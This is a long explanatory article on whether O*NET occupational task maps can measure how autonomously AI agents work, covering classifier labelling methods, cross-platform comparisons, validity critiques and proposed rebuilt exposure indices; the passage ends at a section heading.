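# Can occupational task maps measure the autonomy of AI agents?

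## Occupational task maps and agent autonomy: the basic ideas

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each entry describes the tasks people do in one occupation, the skills and knowledge they need, and the conditions they work in. Job seekers, employers and state workforce agencies have used it for years. Researchers who study artificial intelligence now use it heavily because it breaks jobs into pieces small enough to compare with what a machine does. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a review for the O*NET program, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) looked closely at 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data.

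An occupational task map is one product of that research. It matches AI conversations, agents' actions, software tools or test problems to O*NET tasks, then links those tasks to occupations. Researchers and AI companies now make such maps for AI agents, systems that act through software tools, to identify the jobs in which agents are at work. Whether these maps can also measure how independently the agents work is disputed.

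### How O*NET is built

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses version 30.2 of the O*NET database, which covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. The current release, O*NET 31.0, has 18,838 pairs. Each task statement is a single sentence. For example, the O*NET OnLine entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* has 28 task statements, including "Prepare trial balances of books" and "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information."

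O*NET links each task to one or more of 2,087 detailed work activities, such as "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data", and groups those activities under 332 intermediate ones. Mouchel and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of distinct tasks appear with the same wording in more than one occupation. To find which occupations share a kind of work, a researcher therefore has to use the detailed activities, which are broader than tasks.

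The task ratings come mostly from workers. The Department of Labor collects data on about 200 occupations a year. Under the survey design that the O*NET program filed with the government's budget office, a contractor samples workplaces where an occupation is common and then samples workers inside them. The contractor aims for 20 completed copies of each of three questionnaires but accepts 15. All three contain the same task questions, so at least 45 people normally rate the tasks of an occupation surveyed this way. Where workers are hard to reach, the program recruits experts who know the occupation, and it has relied on them more as response rates have fallen.

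Workers indicate whether a task is part of their job. Those who answer yes rate its importance and report how often they do it, on a scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The National Center for O*NET Development's *O*NET Data Dictionary 30.2* (2026) classifies a task as core to an occupation if at least 67 percent of workers find it relevant and its mean importance is 3.0 or higher, and as supplemental otherwise.

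The survey has no question about how long a task takes, and its ratings are incomplete. Both gaps affect everything built on it. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) turn the frequency answers into shares of working time, so they have to assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long each time. A trial balance that takes an afternoon then counts the same per occurrence as a two-minute check of a figure. They count "daily" as 260 occurrences a year and "more than monthly" as 24. They found frequency and relevance ratings for only about 12,500 of some 18,000 distinct tasks in an earlier release. Analysts write some task lists before any worker has rated them. In version 30.2, for example, the sample rows for heart specialists, dated December 2025, have no worker responses. O*NET also lists job postings, web research and machine learning among its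 sources.

Finally, each O*NET occupation has a code based on the Standard Occupational Classification, the list that federal statistical agencies use to sort workers, with finer divisions where O*NET needs them. The codes let the O*NET program add Bureau of Labor Statistics figures to each job description. For example, there were 1,613,400 bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2024, and their median wage was $50,670 in 2025. Much of the appeal of task maps is that a researcher who has matched an AI record to an occupation can also look up how many people do that job and what they earn.

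In its survey design, the program says its estimates help distinguish occupations but may miss subtle differences between jobs in different industries. It did not design the task list to classify machine activity.

### From a record to a job

In a hypothetical case, a company connects an agent to its accounting software and gives it 40 supplier invoices to reconcile. The agent opens each invoice, looks up its purchase order, posts the 37 invoices that match and flags the three that do not. The log contains a few hundred tool calls, each a single use of one tool.

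A researcher first labels the log by passing it, or a summary of it, to a language model classifier, which is a language model prompted to choose a label from a fixed list. Here the list is the O*NET task statements, which is far too long to read through for every record, so the classifier usually searches it in stages. It returns "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information." This label fits well but leaves out the flagging, which is closer to another bookkeeping statement about reconciling records and reporting discrepancies.

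The researcher then has to link the task label to an occupation. If the researcher uses the statement as it stands, the occupation is bookkeeping, because the statement is in the bookkeepers' list. If the researcher goes by similarity of work, many occupations may match. For one cashiers' task, adding up the payments received in a period and reconciling them with sales, O*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 41-2011.00* gives 30 occupations with related tasks, including billing clerks, payroll clerks, butchers and taxi drivers. The researcher must then assign the record to one occupation, assign it to all of them, or divide it among them.

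The next step is to score each occupation. One common score is the occupation's share of all records. Another, which Putka and colleagues describe from a study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is the fraction of an occupation's tasks that appear in the data at least once. If the invoice log were the only bookkeeping record, bookkeepers would score 1 task out of 28, or 3.6 percent, on this second measure. A thousand more logs just like it would leave that score unchanged, but each one would raise bookkeepers' share of all records.

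Finally, someone reads the result as showing that agents work in bookkeeping, an occupation of 1.6 million people. Very little of that claim comes from the log, which contains no job title. The map would look the same whether the person who started the agent was a bookkeeper, a restaurant owner who has never employed one, or an engineer trying out the software on old files. The label also doesn't show whether a person checked the 37 postings before the money went out.

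### Capabilities, use, tools and benchmarks

Occupational task maps that look alike may describe different things, and much confusion comes from mistaking one kind for another.

Some measures describe what AI could do. The best known, by Eloundou and colleagues, rates a task as exposed if access to a language model, alone or with added software, would cut the time it takes by at least half. An exposure index combines such ratings into a score for each occupation, using rules that vary between indexes. Invoice matching would count toward bookkeeping's score once a model could speed it up enough, even if no bookkeeper had ever used AI for it.

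Other maps describe what people use AI for, based on records such as the invoice log. These maps record real behaviour, but only on the platform that supplied the records. Mouchel and colleagues point out that capability measures may be too high and usage measures too low. They suspect, for example, that the 48 percent exposure Eloundou and colleagues assigned to general pediatricians is too high. Usage measures may be too low for lawyers, because a general chatbot's records don't include the AI work they do in specialist legal products.

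A third kind of map is a catalogue of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,000 tools offered through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that supply tools to agents under an open standard. Software development and IT account for 67 percent of the tools. Finance and business management account for 18 percent of published tools but only 5 percent of server downloads, so supply is not a reliable measure of use. An invoice-matching tool would count toward the 18 percent even if no agent had ever called it.

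Benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems developers use to test AI systems, are the remaining candidate for mapping to tasks. The mapping would show which parts of a job the tests cover. The OECD has proposed a similar approach. It rates AI in nine areas of ability, such as language and problem solving, and would compare those ratings with the abilities each task requires. In June 2026, Putka and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attempt to do this at scale.

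Only the usage map is based on what agents have done for people, so it has the best claim to be evidence about autonomy. But its records may include many ordinary chats in which the AI took no action.

### Agents and autonomy

Anthropic's study of how people use agents, as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Researchers can apply this definition by looking for tool calls, but it is broad. It covers both a system that looks up one invoice when asked and one that runs the whole payables department overnight.

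Autonomy is the degree to which an agent operates without human direction and oversight in a given deployment. It depends on the arrangement between people and the system, so the same model can have a lot of autonomy in one office and almost none in another. Delegated autonomy is what people actually grant the agent, while capability is what it could handle if they let it. Suppose the company with the 40 invoices requires a clerk to approve every posting. The agent may be able to do the whole job alone, but the company has delegated only the matching. If the company later drops the approval step, delegated autonomy rises sharply while the model, the task and the O*NET label stay the same.

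AI agents seem to exercise less autonomy than they could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported on millions of interactions with agents, including those in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to the summary posted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest uninterrupted sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Running time is only a rough measure of autonomy, though, since a long session may just reflect a large task.

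The O*NET survey includes a question that resembles a measure of autonomy. It asks workers how much freedom they have to make decisions, and 34 percent of bookkeeping clerks answered "limited freedom". That figure describes the clerks' standing with their employers, so it would be a mistake to apply it to an AI agent that does the same task.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable to the extent that different raters, or the same rater on different days, get the same result. If one person labels the invoice log as bookkeeping and another labels it as stock-keeping, the labelling is less reliable. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

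A measure is valid if it captures what people take it to capture. A classifier that labelled every spreadsheet session as bookkeeping would be perfectly reliable but often wrong. Mouchel and colleagues, following earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach, treat an exposure score as a measurement of something that can't be observed directly, so whoever publishes the score has to argue for its validity. The argument can draw on several kinds of evidence, and a measure may do well on one kind and badly on another.

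Content validity concerns coverage. If people in an office spend all day checking the work of software agents, a task list with no statement for that work would have poor content validity as a description of the office. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same thing, so two indices of exposure to AI should give bookkeepers roughly the same rank. Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard, as when the occupations with high exposure scores turn out to be the ones whose workers use AI most. Validity also extends to the consequences of using a score. If a state allocated its retraining money according to a usage map of one chatbot, it would miss workers whose employers had bought a different product, even if the map described the chatbot accurately.

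### Three positions

People who make and use these measures disagree about how far to rely on them. Some think task maps are good enough, because a public list that covers the whole economy gives a workable picture of where agents act, even with errors. Others, including Mouchel and colleagues, want to rebuild the measures by stating the design choices, recomputing the results under the alternatives, and re-estimating the scores as AI systems change. Still others think task labels are the wrong tool for measuring autonomy, and that researchers must measure it directly from records of how much people let agents do, as Anthropic tried to do.

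## The case for task maps as a working measure

The people who build task maps admit that the maps are rough but defend them as a working measure. They argue that AI use changes by the month, that most of the evidence is in companies' private logs, and that a rough map of millions of records is available sooner and covers more work than the alternatives. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic made this argument in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). They used Claude to match a million of its own conversations to O*NET tasks and called the result an imperfect snapshot. They wrote that forecasts, periodic surveys and controlled experiments could not track what people did with AI as the systems improved.

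### What the builders get from a map

Because O*NET's occupations come with employment and wage figures, Handa and colleagues could compare the work people brought to Claude with the work Americans do for pay, without asking users about their jobs. Occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree accounted for 54 percent of the conversations, though they make up only 36 percent of all occupations. Use peaked in the upper quartile of wages and was low at both ends of the wage scale, for anesthesiologists as well as waiters. Sorting the conversations by a list of topics made up for one chatbot could not have produced either finding. Official statisticians also see value in this approach, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses scores that Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, computed at Microsoft from conversations with its Bing Copilot chatbot.

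The list also covers work that AI barely touches, so a map can show where use is missing. In the Claude data, about 36 percent of occupations had some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4 percent had it in at least three quarters. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, later map made from 15 million interactions with Google's own products. According to TechInformed, Gemini activity turned up in 68 percent of detailed occupations, but the median occupation with any use crossed Google's threshold in only 21 percent of its tasks. The builders have findings like this broad but shallow use in mind when they call the maps good enough.

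Task maps also let companies publish findings about conversations that nobody may read. Handa and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which Claude reads the conversations and researchers see totals. They dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. Similarly, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, studied about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's M365 Copilot assistant in the company's "eyes-off" system, which gave no person access to the raw text. They released only totals that drew on at least five users from five customer companies.

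The privacy rules are a particular problem for tracking agents. If two firms let an agent move money on its own, that use would fall below either threshold and be left off the published map, although a regulator would want to know about it before almost anything else. Outsiders also can't recheck the labels. To test their own, Handa and colleagues had to use 150 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and they judged 86 percent of the task labels acceptable. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building its index from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

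Finally, researchers can repeat the same procedure to look for change over time. Tomlinson and colleagues did so for each of the first nine months of 2024. Over that period, the number of kinds of work needed to account for three quarters of what users were trying to do rose from 20 to 28.

### Finding one task among 18,796

A classifier can't easily choose from the whole O*NET list. Handa and colleagues found that the nearly 20,000 task statements would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so they arranged the tasks in a tree. Some newer models accept much longer prompts, but sending the full list with every record would still be expensive.

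To build the tree, they turned each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They grouped neighbouring tasks in batches of about 40 and asked Claude to propose broader tasks that would cover each batch. Claude then removed duplicates, moved every task under the broader one that suited it best, and renamed the broader tasks to match their contents. The tree had 12 groups at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 task statements at the bottom.

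A small Claude model first discards conversations unrelated to any occupation. For each remaining conversation, Claude moves down the tree, picking one top group, one middle group within it, and one task within that. If several occupations share the task, each gets an equal fraction of the conversation.

*How are AI agents used?*, the study of MCP tools by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, reuses this design with a simpler tree. Stein added the occupation's title to each of 18,796 task statements before embedding them, used a standard clustering algorithm to form 400 middle groups, and placed each group under the closest in meaning of 12 fixed headings. The classifier chooses from 12 headings, then on average about 33 middle groups, then about 47 tasks, or roughly 92 options in all. The middle groups hold between 12 and 142 tasks each.

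The saving is large, but the classifier can't correct a mistake at the top level further down. For the invoice-matching tool in the earlier example, it can still reach "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information" if it picks the heading for business management, finance and customer service. If it notices a database query and picks information technology instead, it can no longer reach that statement. Every MCP tool is software, and a programmer usually writes its description, so the classifier seems likely to favor the technology heading somewhat. Stein checked the top level, where human raters agreed with the classifier on 78 percent of servers, and reported results only for that level and for broad groups of occupations.

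Handa and colleagues gave a reason for working with broad occupational categories. They repeated their analysis with a second method, using Clio to cluster 2.8 million conversations by what users had asked for and then matching whole clusters to O*NET tasks. The shares from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. They attributed the drop to O*NET's many near-duplicate tasks. For example, one task statement covers diagnosing hardware and software problems and another covers initial debugging, so a conversation could be matched to either. Confusing the two doesn't affect the broad categories, because both count as computing.

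Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft rejected the tree. They used the 332 intermediate work activities instead of single tasks, and had the model judge all of them for every conversation, 20 at a time. This method is less efficient but more thorough, and the choice matters a great deal when comparing platforms.

### The map applied to agents' tools

Stein's study is the fullest application of a task map to agents. Stein collected 73,338 candidates from public GitHub repositories that had at least one star and were described as MCP servers, from the Smithery registry, and from two popular lists of servers. Stein then removed duplicates and projects without stars, had a Claude model reject entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and kept servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

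Stein took downloads as a stand-in for use. Monthly counts from the two main registries for JavaScript and Python packages were available for 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total. These counts include installations whether or not an agent ever called the tool, and they miss servers that run remotely or that companies copy to their own systems. When a server offers several tools, Stein assumes that one installation means one use of each. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

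Software servers make up two thirds of the catalogue and 90 percent of downloads. On the Smithery registry, which counts actual uses and includes remote servers, software tools account for 75 to 80 percent, so the download figure is probably skewed toward programmers, though software dominates on either count. Thirteen servers, the top 1 percent on the JavaScript registry, account for 79 percent of its downloads, so mislabelling one of them could shift the totals more than thousands of errors elsewhere.

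A second finding is more about what agents can do. Stein sorted the tools into those that gather information, those that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. The classifier sorts tools by their own descriptions and doesn't use O*NET, so this rise is not a success for occupational mapping. Human raters also agreed with the classifier more closely on this sorting than on occupational tasks.

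The rise also makes the mapping harder, because much of it comes from general-purpose tools for operating a browser or a whole computer, which grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads over the period. An agent can use the same browser tool to test a website, order office chairs or fill in a tax return, and all three uses would map to the same place. Stein accepts that tool tracking will become less informative about particular sectors if this continues, and suggests tracking skills instead, which are written instructions for combining an agent's tools to do a job. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) compares skills on GitHub with the 17,951 O*NET task statements that have a valid importance rating, across 748 occupations. The people who contributed these skills are mostly early adopters with technical expertise, yet the skills touch nearly the full range of occupations.

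The builders' case for early warning rests on public tools appearing before AI companies release their own versions. An unofficial server that connects agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August, so someone watching GitHub would have had four to eight months' notice. But this is one case, and it doesn't show how many early servers were never followed by a similar tool from an AI company. The warning may also become less reliable. Stein points out that the method stops working if agents start building their own tools as needed, and by February 2026, 62 percent of new servers showed signs of help from AI coding agents, up from 6 percent a year earlier.

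### From 6.5 to 92 percent

A shared list of occupations should let researchers compare platforms. Stein compared the download data with published results for six AI services, and two of the occupational groups illustrate the results fairly well. Comet is Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, and the Claude API lets developers build Claude into their own software.

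| Source of records | Period | What the share counts | Computer and mathematical (%) | Office and administrative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | Jan–Sep 2024 | Conversations | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| Comet | Jul–Oct 2025 | Queries | 30.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude.ai | Nov 2025 | Conversations | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–Jun 2025 | Usage, read off a chart | 36.6 | 7.9 |
| Claude API | Nov 2025 | API usage | 51.7 | 15.1 |
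| OpenRouter | May–Nov 2025 | Tokens (units of text) | 58.0 | 3.0 |
| Public MCP tools | Nov 2024–Feb 2026 | Downloads | 92.0 | 1.1 |

Computing jobs make up 1.8 percent of the world's workforce, so they are overrepresented in every service. But the figures differ fourteenfold, and the lowest and highest come from the two most unusual methods.

The Bing Copilot figure is low partly because of how Tomlinson and colleagues label conversations. They found on average about three activities in what the user wanted and six in what the AI did, while Handa and colleagues allow one task per conversation. Activities such as explaining technical details belong to dozens of occupations, so dividing them up spreads each conversation across many occupations, which Stein notes flattens the distribution. Tomlinson and colleagues also score occupations from the same conversations by how many of an occupation's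 activities show real and successful use, rather than by its share of traffic. Computing occupations come out at the very top on that score, so the low figure doesn't mean that Bing's users had little interest in computing.

Comet's 30.4 percent is the share of queries that came from users in computing careers, whatever the queries were about. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) sorted users into career clusters and reported how many queries came from each, so a programmer who asks Comet to find running shoes adds to the computing share. Personal use made up 55 percent of agent queries. When Yang and colleagues sorted the queries by content, the subtopics they listed above 5 percent were coursework, shopping, research, document editing, account management and social media, but not programming.

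The 92 percent for MCP tools comes from registries that programmers use to install software, and it is weighted by downloads. When each tool counts equally, the share drops to 65.8 percent.

Two comparisons within Anthropic's data come closer to separating the effect of users from the effect of methods. Anthropic (2026) describes using Claude to label both chat and API records from November 2025, and the computing share was nearly 16 points higher for the API. Most of that gap is probably real, because developers building products bring different work from people typing into a chat window. The second comparison, from the earlier data of Handa and colleagues, uses the same conversations and changes only how they are counted. Technology tasks were nearly 50 percent of conversations when counted by top-level group in the tree, and computing occupations were 37.2 percent when counted by occupation.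 Changing the counting method moved the result by about 12 points, almost as much as the gap between chat and the API.

The open index of Somerstep and colleagues shows how much results can change when the data and the method both change. They matched each WildChat conversation to up to three tasks. Arts occupations then ranked above computing, and only 0.4 percent of occupations had use in at least 75 percent of their tasks, a tenth of the Claude figure. They also found surprisingly heavy use in protective services, the group that includes police and guards, because O*NET lists translation among that group's tasks and translation requests were therefore counted there.

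So users and methods both contribute, and for the extreme figures method probably contributes more. The four sources in the table that include systems able to take actions (Comet, the Claude API, OpenRouter and the MCP tools) have a higher average computing share than the three chatbots. But three of those four are also channels that programmers use, so we can't tell from the table whether agents are mostly programmers' tools or only look that way because of where researchers were able to observe them. Google's map doesn't help, because Google's *Understanding the AI economy* leaves out agentic coding and the company's enterprise platforms.

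Task maps allow comparisons, but in a narrower range of cases than their builders claim. A team can learn something by applying the same procedure to two groups of users, or to the same users a year apart, and looking at the difference. Shares reported by different teams should not be subtracted from one another.

### One score per occupation

Stein used a question from the O*NET survey to judge whether agents work where mistakes have serious consequences. Workers report what effect their decisions usually have on other people, or on their employer's reputation and finances, and O*NET averages the answers into a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation. Stein treated scores below 50 as low stakes and scores above 75 as high, and gave every tool the score of the occupation to which the classifier had matched it. Most action tools fell in the middle, in occupations such as computer systems administration.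 Finance had far more tools in high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

The score describes a person's whole job, but a tool does only a small part of it. In the invoice example, a tool that renames a file and a tool that pays a supplier would both get the bookkeepers' average score. In Stein's own examples, a server that grades students in bulk counts as low stakes and one that creates Word documents counts as medium, though students might well rank them the other way round. Stein also found that tools in high-stakes occupations typically handle the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

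The proxy is meant to show how thousands of tools are spread across occupations, not to rate any single tool. Stein calls the absolute values meaningless and left the numbers off the chart's axis. In a large enough collection, some tools will score too high and others too low. Handa and colleagues trust broad categories more than single tasks for the same reason.

Averaging over many tools works for errors that are as likely to go one way as the other. The medical tools show a different kind of error. If tools regularly do the safer parts of dangerous jobs, the occupation's stakes score overstates the stakes for the whole group, and adding more tools won't correct it. General-purpose tools can cause the opposite error. A browser tool classified under software testing keeps that occupation's score even when an agent uses it to transfer money. Private tools are missing from the data, which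 is why Stein describes the count of high-stakes tools as a lower bound. With errors in both directions and no estimate of their size, it's hard to say whether the total is too high or too low. The stakes score also explains only about 3 percent of the variation in how many tools an occupation has, so there isn't much of an overall pattern to rely on.

Task maps have a better record as a guide to what to investigate. After finding many tools in high-stakes financial jobs, Stein looked at payments separately, using the classifier to sort servers by whether they could display information, create a payment request, pay through an outside service, or pay directly. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That count doesn't use occupations or survey scores. The UK AI Security Institute developed the monitor with the Bank of England,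 and Stein presents it as an early scan that helps officials decide which firms to interview and which usage records to request. Officials would still have to find out what the payment agents were allowed to do alone, which Stein notes depends on how their owners configure them.

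## The case for rebuilding the measures

A second group of researchers wants to keep measuring AI against tasks but distrusts the current scores. They mainly criticize the exposure index by Eloundou and colleagues. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues treat as the benchmark, GPT-4 labelled O*NET's tasks in 2023. The prompt gave it no evidence about what AI could do and did not ask for reasoning that a reader could check. Economists still use those labels in 2026 studies of employment. Much of this criticism also applies to the maps of agents' tools, which depend on a language model's reading of one-sentence task statements.

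### Why a score needs an argument

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought ideas about measurement from the social sciences to computer science. It separates a construct, which researchers want to know about but cannot observe, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces a number for it. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which applies this framework to ranking algorithms, gives teacher quality as an example of a construct. A school might measure it with exam results, but would have to show that good results reflect good teaching rather than, say, wealthy parents.

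Exposure to AI is a construct of the same kind. Nobody can look up whether AI could halve the time bookkeepers spend matching invoices, because the answer depends on the AI model, the firm's software and what counts as matching. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that the framework treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. A score can therefore be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

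One of the framework's tests, discriminant validity, checks whether a measure is capturing something other than what it is meant to. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) predicted with 81.1 percent accuracy which tasks GPT-4 had labelled as unexposed, using only whether a task involves the physical world. Adding their ratings of cognitive difficulty and regulation didn't help. That was a sensible dividing line for a text-only model in 2023, but it means the index largely measures whether work happens at a computer.

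Mouchel and colleagues rely on a 1995 article by the psychologist Samuel Messick for the point that validity extends to a score's consequences. Their November 2026 experiment showed that a different but defensible scoring method can remove most low-paid workers from the highly exposed group.

### Dated evidence in place of a model's opinion

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, May 2026) proposes a standard for any exposure score that informs policy. The score should rest on evidence from outside the model, outsiders should be able to inspect the reasoning behind it, and researchers should re-estimate the score as AI changes.

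Researchers have built a pipeline to show that rebuilding the measures is feasible. Its library holds more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 abstracts of academic papers on AI and work. For each task in each occupation, software searches the library and keeps the most relevant passages. A language model reads them along with O*NET survey data on the occupation, such as how much exactness matters, and rates whether an AI agent could halve the time the task takes. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. For invoice matching, a reader could see which reports the model used, when they were published, and how it got from them to a label. The November version runs on a schedule, rates a task again only when its top five passages change, and keeps earlier releases for comparison.

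It is harder to say whether news and abstracts are better evidence than a model's own judgement. They did make the labels more consistent. Raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20 percent of labels when the model had no evidence to read, and under 1.6 percent when it did. But consistent labels aren't necessarily accurate, since a model may well repeat the same mistake each time it reads the same promotional article.

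To validate the labels, the team asked five people to choose between the labels made with and without evidence in 200 cases where the two differed. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1 percent of cases and the other label in 24.3 percent. However, the five were authors and members of their research group, and they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.36). The team made further comparisons while developing the November index but did not count them as evidence, partly because it had hand-picked the items. It acknowledges that no outside group of people has validated the labels.

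The November results also weaken the claim that evidence improves the scores. Mouchel and colleagues gave the models the passages, the survey data and a stricter reasoning procedure. The average task score fell from 0.465 to 0.311, but the models got no better at ranking the tasks people use Claude for above the rest. The lower average may be closer to the truth, but nobody has a true value to compare it with. Because Mouchel and colleagues made all three additions at once, we also can't tell how much the news articles contributed.

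The library also has gaps, because its news comes from English-language outlets that cover AI in offices far more than AI in physical work. A low score for roofers may only mean that journalists haven't written about AI in roofing. The articles are therefore more useful as a record of what the model read than as proof of what AI can do. Testing AI directly on the tasks would give stronger evidence, but doing this for 18,796 occupation-task pairs would take a huge amount of work.

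A record of how scores were produced is still worth having. Court reporters, for example, score 0.96 on the benchmark and 0.21 on one version of the November index, a surprising drop for a job that consists largely of turning speech into text. A reader who doubts the new score can trace it to individual labels and passages, but the old score has no such record.

### What industrial psychologists found missing

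Putka and colleagues wrote their review for the O*NET program from the perspective of industrial psychology, a field that has studied job performance for about a century. They found that economists and computer scientists had made little use of that research when measuring AI's effect on work.

Most of the studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed treat a job as a list of tasks. Psychologists also look at contextual performance, which includes cooperating, helping colleagues and doing more than the job formally requires. Putka and colleagues expect, though they offer no data, that AI will affect this side of work much less, so indices built only from tasks may overstate its effect on whole jobs. They also doubt that averaging task scores describes a job well, because tasks depend on one another. For example, a clerk who has matched 37 of 40 invoices may be the only person who can explain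 to a supplier what is wrong with the other three.

Qualified raters are also hard to find. A rater who knows bookkeeping may know little about AI, and vice versa. Averaging ratings evens out individual quirks but doesn't supply knowledge that none of the raters has. Putka and colleagues therefore propose having several language models do the rating, arguing that a model can draw on knowledge of both the occupation and AI.

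One proposal has 16 indices. Four concern what workers need to know. They measure whether AI can show the knowledge and general skills an occupation requires, and which software skills and skills from job postings relate to AI. Four rate task performance, both for single tasks and for an occupation's tasks as a set, and four do the same for contextual performance. The last four rate overall performance, using either O*NET's description of the occupation or individual job postings. Outside the first group, the indices come in pairs, one for automation, where AI acts without human approval, and one for augmentation, where a person stays responsible for decisions.

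As of June 2026, all 16 were only proposals, and the contextual ones looked the weakest. O*NET has no list of contextual behaviours, so language models would write the list and then rate the behaviours on it. Neither step would draw on a survey of workers.

Putka and colleagues would check the indices by running each model several times and specifying in advance which indices should agree. For example, two measures of contextual performance should correlate more strongly with each other than with a measure of task performance that uses the same method. These checks could expose an index that reflects only its method, but they would be less likely to catch an error that all the models share. Some of the older indices used for comparison are also the ones Mouchel and colleagues consider unvalidated. Putka and colleagues have not yet worked out how a policymaker should combine 16 scores into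 a decision.

The two rebuilding projects differ in how much they trust language models. Putka and colleagues suggest that the rating prompt could refer to a white paper that a language model has written on the state of AI, which would hardly count as external evidence under the May standard. They are also milder in their criticism of existing approaches. According to HumRRO, the research organisation where Putka and Voss work, the aim was to add to those approaches without challenging their value.

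### One score or several

Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, object to giving an occupation a single exposure score. They describe a plumber sent to fix a burst pipe. A language model can already draft the scheduling message and issue the invoice, but no AI system in use can crawl under the sink. A single score for plumbers averages the tasks AI can do with those it can't.

Gao and Huang used language models to split 1,961 of O*NET's detailed work activities into 15,817 small steps, then grouped the steps by their wording. On an exposure scale from 0 to 1, activities dominated by physical work with tools averaged 0.054, while planning and design averaged 0.499. The six groups in between were within 0.107 of one another, so a middling score is weak evidence of what kind of work an activity involves. The extremes had also traded places since Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates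 of which jobs computers could take over, which put physical work with tools at the exposed end. Gao and Huang accept that part of the reversal comes from a change in what researchers count as automation.

Their own groups can also mislead. One group, which they call diagnostic analysis, combined monitoring physical equipment (scored 0.031) with analysing data (0.604) because the descriptions used similar words. Language models produced both the steps and the scores.

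Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga keep O*NET's tasks but replace the single score with three ratings, each from 0 to 4.

| Level | Cognitive complexity (C) | Deployment difficulty (D) | Regulatory restriction (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | Purely digital | No barrier |
| 1 | A manual could cover it | Sensing or moving around | Social or market norm |
| 2 | Judgement in context | Handling objects in a controlled setting | Professional standards or liability |
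| 3 | Expert synthesis | Handling objects in an unpredictable setting | Government statute |
| 4 | Creating new knowledge | Split-second physical coordination | Act that requires a human being |

The argument for scoring the three separately is that they change at different speeds. AI's reasoning improves within months, robots take longer, and laws can take a decade or more. A single score can't show which of them limits what AI can do on a task. Matching the 40 invoices would probably rate C1, D0 and R0, since a clerk could follow a manual, the work is all on a computer, and no rule forbids AI assistance.

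The researchers first split tasks that combine different kinds of work, such as "Diagnose and repair heating systems", which pairs hard thinking with hands-on labour. This gave them 23,850 items. Three language models from different companies rated each item, and where they disagreed, they read one another's reasoning and rated it again. By March 2026, the researchers put 40.2 percent of US working time in tasks that need no more than judgement in context, are purely digital, and face no professional or legal barrier. Lowering the cognitive limit by one level reduces the figure to 16.2 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on one judgement about what AI can do, but a reader who disagrees can move the limit without rating anything again.

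The ratings are fairly stable. In three complete runs on 420 test items, agreement averaged 85.6 percent for cognitive complexity, 88.6 percent for deployment difficulty and 98.3 percent for regulation. But there is only weak evidence that the regulation ratings are correct. In occupations that US states license, the models marked only about half of the tasks as legally restricted. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expected this, because a nurse needs a licence to give controlled drugs but not to write up notes. That may well be right, but it means the licensing data can't show whether the tasks marked as unrestricted were labelled correctly. For professional standards, they had only ten occupations to test against, and the models detected a barrier in four.

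### More ratings, and still no measure of delegation

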